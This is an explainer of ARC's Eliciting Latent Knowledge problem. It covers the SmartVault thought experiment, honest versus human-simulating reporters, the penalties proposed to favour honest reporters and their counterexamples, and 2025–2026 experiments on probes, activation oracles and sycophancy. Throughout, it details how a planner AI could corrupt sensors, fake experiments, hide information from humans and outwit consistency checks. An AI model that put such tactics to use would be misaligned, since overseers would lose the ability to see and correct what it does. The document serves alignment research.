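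A similar trick deals with sensors that would have been tampered with. A robot arm disables the audio sensor, the operators replace it with an identical one, and someone walks underneath. The operators splice the recordings so that the training target contains a "TAMPERING ACTIVE" signal while the arm is working and footsteps afterwards. A model that predicts silence from the damaged sensor will get the footsteps wrong. The aim is to teach the model to answer as if in a thought experiment. The judge could ask what image would form if light passed through a pinhole at one set of coordinates and landed on a plane at another, instead of asking what a camera would have seen.

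Maxwell extended the method to sensors that can't be built. For an "x-ray" sensor, a person shuffles a deck of cards, shows the camera the nine of hearts and lays it face down on the deck. The operators then write in the x-ray reading themselves, "the top card is the nine of hearts."

Christiano replied that a model trained on such data might learn to predict whatever process produced it. In the card example, that process is an operator writing down something they already know. The model could learn to report what the card is, as a direct translator would, or what the operator believes it to be, as a human simulator would. These reports differ only when somebody has deceived the operator. Maxwell also suggested removing a kind of sensor from the model's prior knowledge. Christiano agreed that this would be a real change, but asked how a model could know much about human civilisation without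 knowing that people can build microphones.

Even a perfect Predict+ might not help. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that takes apart everything in the room and replaces it with replicas. If someone cracks an egg, the machines make the sound and produce a yolk. More realistically, an AI might search for sensors and corrupt any it finds. It would have corrupted the hypothetical camera too, so the tampered reading may be the correct answer to the judge's question.

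One of the contest's prize-winners objected that a small enough sensor should detect the machines before they take over the room. That seems right for most imaginable plans. The counterexample therefore needs a plan that produces no suspicious reading on any instrument at any stage, and it is far from clear that one exists. But under ARC's rules, whoever proposes a method has to show that the bad case is impossible.

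### Experiments afterwards

The owner could also wait until the vault has acted and then investigate. If the diamond appears to be in the room and every sensor appears to work, a second AI might show the owner how to build an x-ray machine, which reveals that the room is empty. An experiment can produce evidence that no fixed camera would have recorded, and the owner doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

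But experiments need working instruments, and the tampering may extend to whatever records the results, much like the delusion box that Ring and Orseau described. It may also extend to the equipment that carries out the experiment, so that the owner sees something other than what the second AI proposed. *Is ELK enough?* considers a plan that undetectably corrupts all the sensors and feeds them the data they would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. Comparing the sensors would not expose this tampering, because their readings would all be consistent with one another.

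One reply is to run the experiment through the sensors and actuators that the AI relies on, because corrupting those would also cripple the AI. Christiano sees three ways this could fail. The AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself, and no longer need the originals. It may hide the information it needs in the fine detail of a video that looks harmless to people. And in some situations it might have a reason to corrupt the sensors even if that reduced its own abilities.

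The opposite error is also possible, because an experiment can create the evidence it is supposed to find. If the second AI is rewarded for showing that something is wrong, it can tamper with a working camera and present the result as evidence. If it can do this in any room, it will produce alarming evidence whether or not anyone had tampered with the camera before. The owner could allow only experiments simple enough to understand, but then a human experimenter would have to catch a very capable manipulator.

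Perhaps the length of the experiment could separate the two cases. Exposing existing tampering ought to take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so the owner might distrust any room in which a short sequence of actions makes things look wrong. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that spends $10N + 100$ steps on tampering that takes $N$ steps to undo. Tampering for $T$ steps then takes

$$N = \frac{T - 100}{10}$$

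steps to expose. The cheapest tampering that the formula allows takes 100 steps, at $N = 0$, so 100 is also the length of the shortest sequence that could make an untouched room look wrong.

| State of the room | Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo the tampering | Steps to tamper from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | Nothing to undo | 100 |
| Lightly tampered | 200 | 10 | 100 |
| Heavily tampered | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
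| More heavily tampered | 2,100 | 200 | 100 |

The test catches the lightly tampered room, where exposing the problem takes only 10 steps. It fails in the heavily tampered room, at 1,100 steps, because exposing the tampering takes 100 steps, as many as tampering with an untouched room from scratch. Christiano writes that exposing it takes longer than tampering from scratch, but by his own formula that is true only beyond 1,100 steps. An owner who used the test to choose between the two rooms would prefer the heavily tampered one, and a planner that learned this would have a reason to tamper more.

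The numbers are made up, and real tampering may not get harder to undo as it gets more thorough. But careful criminals often destroy evidence, so the pattern isn't far-fetched.

### Comparing covert tampering with visible tampering

If the owner can't expose tampering once it is complete, they might recognise it from the plan. Anyone who takes over a camera feed has to specify what it will show, so a slightly different plan could make it show something impossible, such as a diamond floating in mid-air. The owner may not understand either plan, but can tell from the second plan's predicted footage that the camera is no longer showing the room. They can then reject the first plan because it is so similar. Interrupting a plan halfway might also work, if covert and visible tampering begin with the same steps.

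Christiano objects that tampering may be brittle, so that any small change to the plan leads to no tampering at all. In his extreme example, the AI first commits to a hash of its next 50,000 actions, which is a short code that almost any change to those actions would alter. It then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors if its later actions don't match the hash. Action 34,279 might determine what the camera shows. If the owner checks the forecast for a plan with a different action there, the motors lose power in that forecast and the camera keeps working. The changed plan looks harmless, and the owner learns nothing about the original.

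A device like that would be out of place in a vault, and a person who understood that part of the plan would be suspicious at once. Christiano's more realistic version needs no such device. In a chaotic environment, a change at step 17 can affect what is possible at step 140, so an AI may have to prepare early for the exact tampering it will do later. Covert and visible tampering might then share an abstract similarity that an AI can represent, even though the actions look unrelated to a person. An owner who rejects every plan with a visibly bad neighbour will remove the ordinary tampering plans but may be left with the brittle ones.

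### How much weight hardened sensors can bear

ARC favours using many independent sensors, but Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for not relying on them. First, sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system. If they do hold up, it will be only because tampering happens to be hard, and ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. Second, they think it would be needlessly dangerous and unstable to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

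Christiano later set out a more favourable case in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, where the goal is to make tampering harder than the intended task, so that an honest plan is the easiest way to get good readings. Engineers would install redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and pay people to attack them. AI systems could help with the defence. The sensors wouldn't have to detect every attack by themselves, because people could closely examine the recorded actions and readings in any doubtful case and reject it if anything looked avoidably odd. People could also watch for plans that build another machine to do the tampering. Christiano points out that in the modern world it would be almost absurd for a human rebellion to succeed and leave no trace.

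Cryptography might make hardening even stronger. One suggestion is to put a security tag inside the diamond and have the tag continually prove its identity to the camera over a laser link. A thief would have to extract the tag's secret or reroute its signal between two frames. That would be extremely hard even for a very capable attacker, but the operators would need to be sure they had tagged the real diamond.

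Christiano still worries that it isn't obvious what a predictor will treat as a sensor reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, then an AI that seizes the data centre can write any reading, however well the engineers protected the camera. He is also frightened by the idea of a world in which the most capable AI systems all have reason to tamper and only physical defences stop them, because one mistaken assumption or outside shock could make those defences fail.

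Improving the sensors step by step could also hide the danger. Each improvement blocks the tampering plans the planner can currently find, so the system behaves well and the owner gains confidence. A stronger planner may then find a plan that defeats every sensor, and its predicted footage will look as good as the footage predicted for earlier plans that involved no tampering. Christiano warns that such systems could work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

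Most failures are much less sophisticated than this. Extra sensors will expose a broken camera, a thief with one screen, or a crude plan that fakes only one reading. Even with the shared weakness, going from one camera to three cuts the chance that an arbitrary plan goes unnoticed from 0.1 to 0.021. Disagreements between sensors also give researchers examples of tampering to train a detector on. ARC also suggests training some reporters on data held out from the predictor, so that the predictor can't reliably infer how much the people judging it can find out.

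## Asking the predictor whether the footage is real

Adding sensors gives the judge more readings, but the planner can make the new readings look good too. ARC would rather keep the camera footage and let the judge question the predictor about it. As long as the answers are honest, the planner gains nothing by putting a more convincing screen in front of the camera. Training the predictor to give honest answers is hard because nobody can check the answers that matter.

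### Training a reporter on easy cases

Christiano and colleagues describe a design in which the reporter shares all the computation that the predictor uses to work out what is going on, but still has to learn how to turn the result into answers. The operators can't train the reporter on clever tampering, because their own labels for those cases would often be wrong. Instead, they put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that they can tell what happened from the footage and the actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so crudely that they notice. They write down answers they are confident of, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. They hope it will still answer correctly when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

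### Two models of the same vault

To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables directly affect which others. Each node comes with the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

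$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

Once the values of some nodes are known, the rules of probability determine how likely each value of the other nodes is. Calculating these probabilities is called inference.

The predictor's net has nodes for the footage so far ($o$), the actions ($a$) and the footage to come ($o'$). It also has a huge number of hidden nodes, $z$, which might stand for anything from the position of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes $o$ and $a$, infers the rest and reads off $o'$. If the camera will show a diamond only because a robber has tampered with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in $z$. The person's net has the same three visible nodes but its own hidden nodes, $h$, such as "the diamond is in the vault".

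The direct translator starts from $z$. It applies a function $f$ that sets each of the person's nodes from the predictor's nodes, so that $h = f(z)$, and reads the answer from $h$. The human simulator ignores $z$. It takes only $o$, $a$ and the forecast $o'$ from the predictor, infers $h$ as the person would from

$$P_{\text{human}}(h \mid o, a, o'),$$

and reads the answer from that.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the person thinks that 10% of robberies like this one succeed. They see nothing odd in the actions, so they put the chance of a convincing screen at one in a thousand, whether or not the robbery succeeds. The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if the screen is up. After seeing the diamond on camera, the person should believe it is safe with probability

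$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9999.$$

The human simulator gives that answer. But the predictor's nodes represent a screen and an empty pedestal, so the direct translator puts the probability close to zero.

| Case | In the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor stops the robber | Yes | Diamond safe | Diamond safe |
| The robber walks out with the diamond in view | Yes | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
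| The robber tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Yes | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| The robber puts up a perfect screen between two frames | No | Diamond gone | Diamond safe |

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. Both reporters match every label in the first three cases, so their loss is the same. Their answers differ only in the last case, which the operators left out because nobody could label it. Which reporter training finds therefore depends on the training method's inductive bias, the kind of solution it tends to reach when several fit the data equally well. If training finds the human simulator, the judge will approve the screen, and the planner will have as much reason to use it as before.

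No trained network will reason as neatly as a Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a method meant to work in every case must also work if the predictor does reason that way. That is fair under ARC's rules. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting easier to train, though this is more of a guess.

### When the labels contain mistakes

So far we have assumed that the labels are perfect. Suppose instead that a screen fooled the labellers in 5 of 10,000 training cases. The human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the mistakes. The direct translator gets those 5 cases right and therefore has a higher loss, which pushes training towards the simulator. Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback can, in some circumstances, give an AI an incentive to answer honestly, but these 5 labels reward it for repeating a mistake. According to Christiano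 and colleagues, some writers consider such errors the main obstacle to training an honest reporter for very powerful AI.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this part. A wrong label does harm only when the person was confident enough to give one, so they suggest penalising an answer only if a person is sure that some alternative is better. A second AI could point out ways the person might be mistaken, and the person could then decline to label the doubtful cases. The operators could also find the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and recheck or discard them. The acceptable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. Anything well below one in 10,000 would do for 10,000 examples, but a billion examples would require a rate of around one in a billion.

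But even perfect labels only make the two reporters score equally well again. To tell them apart, the operators need cases where the person watching would be fooled and somebody else knows the truth.

### Labels from the person at the controls

One such person is the vault's operator. In ARC's first proposal, a trusted human runs the actuators, tries to fool other humans who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the camera is fine. If a reporter imitates the observer, its answer won't match the label, and training will penalise it.

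The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer. The operator's trick uses only ideas a human could have, so the observer would have understood it if they had thought of flaw number 9. A reporter that does the best inference it can with the human's net could check all one hundred flaws. It will still miss some tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor misses the same ones, so the direct translator would also get them wrong and the two reporters would again do equally well.

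A reporter that predicts what a human operating the vault would say can be wrong when the vault's AI uses something no human knows. For example, a certain pattern of activity might corrupt a computer's memory because of some fact about transistors that physicists haven't discovered. A human operator could produce that pattern only by accident and wouldn't know what it had done, so the reporter will answer that nothing is wrong.

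### Letting AI assistants teach the operator

If people don't know enough, perhaps AI can teach them. Several proposals aim to train trustworthy assistants for work that people can't check as a whole. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person works with AI helpers that each take on part of a question. These proposals break a hard task into pieces until a person can evaluate the smallest ones. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works, and that the assistants honestly do research and explain it. The operator could then learn about the transistors, build a plan around them and label the result correctly.

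The counterexample depends on how much computation it takes to learn something. The predictor learned through gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss. People and their assistants learn by doing experiments and weighing arguments. These two methods may need different amounts of computation to reach the same facts. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds the way it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape.

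The amount of computation matters because ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more than training the unsafe system does. Otherwise, someone in a hurry will skip it. Within that limit, the assistants may not learn everything the predictor has learned. The bad reporter then fits all the labels by imitating a person who has learned everything the assistants could teach, but it gives wrong answers when tampering exploits something only the predictor has learned.

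This counterexample is weaker than the earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that people can't learn everything gradient descent can learn with similar resources, but they admit that someone might be able to show otherwise. The counterexample would also matter less to an owner willing to spend much more on safety than ARC assumes.

### Adopting the model that predicts best

Imitative generalization goes further and uses gradient descent to improve the person's own model of the world. Let $\Delta$ be a possible change to the person's net. The operators train a model to imitate the forecasts the person would make after adopting $\Delta$, then search for the change that does best on past footage. The search also favours changes that the person finds plausible:

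$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\Delta}\Big[\log P_{\text{human}}(\Delta) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(o'_i \mid o_i, a_i, \Delta)\Big].$$

The person adopts $\Delta^*$, runs the vault and labels what happens. Since the search is as powerful as the one that produced the predictor, the person should end up knowing about as much as the predictor does. Nobody has shown that this would work at this scale, but Christiano and colleagues again grant that it does.

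The scheme works only if $\Delta^*$ adds new knowledge without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean. But the search scores nets only on forecast accuracy and plausibility. The highest-scoring net might predict the camera footage extremely well but have no node for the diamond, so the person using it couldn't say whether the diamond is in the vault. It would be worse if the search kept a node labelled "diamond" but changed what it stood for, because the person might not notice.

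### When the predictor has no concept of a diamond

ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues give an exact example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in a large block, and explain the changing totals by imagining objects. One of these, called a "D", has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor has no node for a D, but the direct translator can find one by searching the grid for its five-cell pattern, while the human simulator works backwards from the totals.

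In that example the missing concept does no harm, because anyone who knows the pattern can write down the translation. Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be so easy to translate. They worry most about models whose internal workings don't resemble any concept a person would recognise. Large language models already contain some computations that people can interpret and many that they can't.

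ARC compares the problem to being given our universe's source code by aliens who are simulating it. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the code themselves, but once they had it, they might find the parts that correspond to tables and diamonds within a few years, and the right match might be obvious when they saw it. Since this isn't guaranteed, ARC wants a procedure for recognising the right match in any model. Without one, a person who searches for a translation that fits the labelled cases may find the human simulator again.

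There may not always be a right match to find. Christiano and colleagues say they can't specify precisely what $f$ should do, or explain why such a function should exist. They rely on the idea that two models that both predict the world well must each correspond to it somehow, so going from one model to the world and then from the world to the other model gives a translation. This argument is reasonable for diamonds. They are also unsure how much of the problem is due to mismatched concepts, and put it anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

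When ARC announced the prize contest, it wrote that it suspected better data would never be enough. Training would probably also have to penalise something about how the reporter works, such as its complexity or the computation it uses.

### Why honest answers might generalise anyway

Despite these counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy cases would work, because the predictor already represents what is happening and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. In their experience, people who are optimistic about alignment tend to expect either that such training will work or that weaker AI systems, whose work people can still check, will help solve the problem in time.

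There is some evidence that a model doesn't learn every mistake in its training labels. A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can become more accurate than the weaker model, but *Trust Functions* (2026) points out that it still does worse than a model trained on correct labels. When the new cases differ from the training cases, confidently wrong labels can ruin the strong model's learning altogether. That risk applies here because a vault run by a much stronger AI would differ a great deal from one run by a weak AI.

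*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, tries to make honest generalisation more likely by including a description of the evaluator, including its faults, in each training example. The model can then learn how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator. After training, the operator describes a better evaluator than any in the training examples. For the SmartVault, that might be someone who can see through every screen.

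The first experiment used political writing. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on responses written from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one version with the correct label for each response, another with shuffled labels, and a third with no labels. They then tested all three on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each asking for opposite sides of a topic. With the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training, the correctly labelled model treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for the model trained without labels and 49.4% for the one with shuffled labels, averaged over five training runs. The grader was an AI closely related to the one that wrote the training data, so the researchers treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction more than its exact size.

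The original model, with no extra training, scored 82.0% when given the same instruction to be unbiased, though it also refused requests more often. So the labels recovered less than half of the drop caused by the biased training. A partial recovery is still useful for someone who has to train on flawed feedback.

The second experiment is more like the vault case, because it rewarded a model for agreeing with people who were wrong. Qwen2.5 7B, another small model, had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for calling it correct, where $s$ measured how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In training, $s$ varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The label gave $s$ as a percentage, and the test used a label of 0%, far below anything in training.

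| Training condition | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column seems to count false agreement as a share of all problems, about half of which contained a wrong answer. If so, the models without correct labels agreed with nearly every wrong answer. In six of the nine training runs with correct labels, the model learned to follow the label closely, but in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as it had been at the start.

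The reward formula makes the success less surprising. During training, $s$ was below 1 half the time, and correcting a wrong answer then earned more reward than agreeing with it. The model could learn to correct people whose label was below about 67% and then do the same at 0%. Without the label, agreeing with a wrong answer and correcting it both earned an average reward of 1, so training did not favor honesty. In the first experiment, too, "unbiased" falls between points of view the model had already seen. A vault owner would need the model to go beyond every evaluator in its training data, to one who knows things none of them knew.

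*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also considers that a model might ignore a description of an evaluator who doesn't exist. It might instead treat the label as a clue to which real people are judging and answer as they would, which would make it a human simulator again. The researchers think a description of a hypothetical evaluator will still affect the model's answers to some extent, because the labels were a reliable guide to what earned reward in training, but they say they are uncertain. They also accept that the descriptions will contain mistakes, but argue that it is easier to describe flawed feedback accurately than to give flawless feedback. This seems right for known biases and less so for tricks nobody has thought of.

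### Reading answers from inside the model

Another line of work uses the model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, instead of its answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something very like ARC's starting proposal. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it on harder questions. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe distinguished safe computer commands from malicious ones with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that learned from the commands themselves scored at most 0.75 when 99% or more of their examples were safe. On the smaller 8B model, the probe scored only 0.67.

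The same study found a failure that closely resembles human simulation. When the researchers added a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation reduced accuracy by less than five points for most methods. When the researchers asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct, every method except one type of ensemble gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the methods pick up whatever feature stands out most in the model. They warn that where nobody has the right answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes a disaster.

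A model seems to represent truth and human belief separately, at least in some cases. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the signal for falsehoods people of a past era believed is almost at right angles to the signal for truth, which should help anyone trying to select one without the other. However, the truth signal may instead track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and a good enough screen would make "the diamond is safe" sound very likely.

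In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built what amounts to a reporter for language models, and their results are the best evidence for the optimists. They trained one model to answer questions in English about another's activations, using about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions the other model had received, and others were about the text just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, where the model follows a hidden instruction, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52%.

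Nobody could have worked out these secrets from the prompts alone, so a reporter that only imitated a person reading the prompts would have failed. The oracle had also never seen activations from a model with this kind of extra training, so it did generalise from easy questions to hidden facts. But 21% is far too low for a judge to rely on, and "moon" is a concept that people and language models share, so the test doesn't address ARC's worry about mismatched concepts. More training doesn't always help. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the activations of models with secrets can leave an oracle unable to read particular concepts.

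A reporter also can't report information the predictor has lost. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, loses track of hidden objects. The model's encoder turns visible footage into an internal description, and its predictor fills in the description of whatever is hidden. Xie and Alanwar made simple animations of a ball moving into a region hidden from the model, then checked whether the predictor's description of that region was closer to a world where the ball was still there or to one where it had vanished. In one version of the model, the description was closer to the world with the ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none about a quarter of a second later. When the scene was hidden in other ways, that version's description still included the ball for about a second.

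When a box closed over the ball, the encoder retained the information that the ball was inside, but the predictor did not. A probe could read the box's contents from the encoder with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds. That probe, applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, found the ball in only 2% of scenes. After 3,000 more training steps on similar animations, the predictor's output included the ball every time, but it kept including the ball for a while even when later frames showed the place empty. Nvidia's Cosmos, which works differently, kept track of a ball in a stationary box for two seconds but lost track of one in a moving box.

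These scenes are short and artificial, and training would more strongly reward keeping track of a hidden diamond if the predictor's forecasts depended on it. Still, a thief carrying a diamond out of the room in a bag is much like a ball in a moving box. If the predictor lost track of the diamond, a reporter that read only the predictor's output could translate it perfectly and still report to the judge that the bag was empty.

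## Training penalties meant to favour the honest reporter

Suppose the predictor does keep track of the diamond. Training on cases that people can label still leaves the direct translator and the human simulator tied, because both match the labels. But they work differently inside, so the operators could break the tie with a penalty on how a reporter computes its answers. Machine-learning researchers call an added term like this a regulariser. Training then minimises

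$$\text{loss on labelled answers} + \lambda \times \text{penalty},$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. If both reporters match every label, any $\lambda$ above zero favours the one with the lower penalty. Mistaken labels make this harder. With 5 wrong labels in 10,000, as in the earlier example, and a loss of 1 for each mismatch, the direct translator starts 0.0005 behind. Its advantage on the penalty, multiplied by $\lambda$, then has to exceed 0.0005.

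Christiano and colleagues worked through five penalties and found a counterexample to each, though some of the counterexamples are much more convincing than others.

### Shorter and faster reporters

The simplest penalty is on the reporter's complexity, which the operators might measure by summing the squares of its parameters. The human simulator has to contain everything the person believes about how robbers, cameras and diamonds affect one another. The direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, so it ought to be simpler. The operators could increase this advantage by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is. The direct translator would then need only a few definitions, while the human simulator would still need most of the person's beliefs. A trustworthy narrow reporter would also help train a general one, which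 would have to agree with it.

But definitions get longer as the predictor's model of the world gets more detailed. In the Game of Life example, the direct translator finds an object by searching for its pattern of cells, so it has to store every cell in the pattern. The person's rule for the same object, such as that it moves diagonally at a steady speed, hardly gets longer as the object grows. For large enough objects, the human simulator is therefore the shorter program. A definition of "person" in terms of atoms or fields might have the same problem. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they say existing neural networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation long.

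A penalty on computation time is meant to favour the direct translator because it can look up answers that the predictor has already computed. The human simulator has to search the person's model for the best explanation of the footage to answer even one question. But looking up an answer takes longer in a bigger predictor. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes and the answer depends on one in a thousand of them. The direct translator has to read ten billion nodes, so a human simulator that needs only a billion steps is faster.

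This counterexample fails if the training questions force the human simulator to do very hard inference, because the direct translator could reuse the predictor's results and keep its advantage. Some inference is infeasible, such as working out a message from its encrypted form, but the predictor usually can't do it either, so the direct translator gains nothing. The operators would need questions that are hard for someone who has only the footage but easy for someone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset of such questions, and left it for further research.

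### The robber who waits

The predictor computes the forecast footage last, after everything that causes it. A reporter that needs the finished footage to report the diamond's location looks suspicious, since the direct translator can read the earlier results. The operators could therefore penalise the reporter for all the computation that produces the values it reads. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation. Otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself.

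Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a screen, and the screen later rips on camera. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also predicted the rip, because the rip affects what the person will conclude.

A more careful robber first tampers with the camera so well that no clue can reach the person, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. If he can't make the theft undetectable, he leaves. Once the tampering is complete, the person's belief is certain even though the robber hasn't yet decided whether to steal the diamond.

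| Case (invented figures) | Truth known after | Person's belief known after |
|---|---|---|
| A screen hides the theft, then rips | 20 steps | 80 steps |
| The robber makes detection impossible, then decides | 60 steps | 10 steps |

A bad reporter can exploit the second case by looking for proof either that the diamond will be safe or that the person will believe it is safe, and stopping as soon as it finds one. In the second case it says "safe" after 10 steps, before the robber has made up his mind.

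Training can favour this shortcut only if it saves time on labelled cases, and the operators try to leave out any case where somebody could have fooled them. But suppose a robber tampers with the camera undetectably and then fails to open a door. The diamond is safe and looks safe, so the label is correct, and the shortcut still saves time. The operators can't remove such cases because they can't see the tampering. These cases may be rare, though, and then a penalty on wrong answers might still outweigh the time saved if the shortcut causes any visible mistakes.

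The cheating reporter is partly useful because half of its search is for proof that the diamond really is safe, which requires direct translation. Christiano and colleagues hope to separate the two halves through imitative generalization, in which a person with AI help would learn the same techniques in a usable form and later keep only the honest one. They thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that improved penalties would usually force a bad reporter to contain a direct translator in the first place.

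### A reporter that fits only one predictor

The direct translator depends on the layout of one particular predictor. To say whether a diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would mean nothing in a predictor with a different layout. The human simulator reads only the nodes for the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores those in the same way. This difference suggests penalising reporters that work with many predictors. The operators would search for the simplest predictor with which the same reporter gives plausible answers, then penalise the reporter according to how much more complex the real predictor is.

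An example with invented lengths shows why this could help. Suppose the predictor takes 100 pages to describe, the direct translator 60 and the human simulator 40. Described separately, the predictor and translator take 160 pages, while the predictor and simulator take 140. But the translator's definitions also reveal a lot about how the predictor works. If they shorten the predictor's description by 50 pages, the predictor and translator together take only 110 pages, which is less than the 140 for the predictor and simulator.

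A bad reporter can include its own description of the predictor. Before each answer, it checks one random part of the description against the actual predictor and gives a nonsense answer if they don't match. It then works with only one predictor and needs hardly any extra computation. With a 100-page predictor, the description makes this reporter 140 pages long, so the honest pair still wins. With a 10-page predictor, the bad reporter is only 50 pages long. The translator can shorten the predictor's description by at most 10 pages, so the honest pair takes at least 60 pages and loses.

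The counterexample therefore needs a predictor that takes enormous computation to run but has a short description. A Game of Life simulator meets both conditions, since the same three rules cover any number of cells. A predictor for the real world would also need a description of the starting conditions, including all its information about human psychology, and that description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the penalty but don't consider the question completely settled.

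### Comparing answers across cases

Each of a human simulator's answers is meant to be convincing on its own, so someone who compares many of them might find inconsistencies. If two nearly identical plans both tamper with the cameras but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that flags only that one may be reporting what a person could detect.

Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example, in which some plans repeatedly access one location in a computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49%. The person notices the memory accesses but doesn't see why they matter, and puts the chance at 1%. Both put the chance that the vault really stops the robber at 1%. The diamond will therefore look safe in about half of the forecasts. In each of those, the human simulator reaches the conclusion the person would,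 that either somebody tampered with the camera or the vault worked, with equal probability.

| For plans with the memory accesses | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | About 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | About 25% |
| Both | About 0.5% | About 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 0.5% | About 6% |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence look like strong alternatives, although nothing in the vault connects them. (The report gives 0.5% for the human simulator's probability that both happened, but its own assumptions imply about half that.) The pattern comes from the person's reasoning, since either event alone would explain the picture. The operators could penalise a reporter whose answers show such patterns.

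To pass, a bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, look for patterns that would give it away, and change enough answers to hide them. It would need information about which way the person's expectations are wrong. Getting this information by running a huge predictor many times would take more computation than honest translation. In the counterexample, the predictor is a trillion times the size of the person's model, but the reporter can get the information with less computation from a model only twice the size of the person's. Any mistake that this middle-sized model reveals in the person's beliefs is probably real.

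It is far from obvious that such a convenient model would exist, or that the bad reporter could keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues call their argument against consistency checks very far from watertight. There is also some encouragement for such checks in complexity theory, where a weak questioner can verify much more by questioning two powerful witnesses separately than by questioning one, because neither witness knows what the other has been asked.

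"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that, to protect a real vault at short notice, one could train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator reports tampering only when a person would, so a report that surprises people probably came from an honest reporter. The rule stops working if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other.

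### What the prize contest turned up

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals. A proposal could win without solving the whole problem if it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published. The top prize was for proposals that were new to ARC and either looked very promising or took a new idea to break.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals in time for the first round, and its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight people who shared $70,000. ARC eventually received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000, and most of the submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

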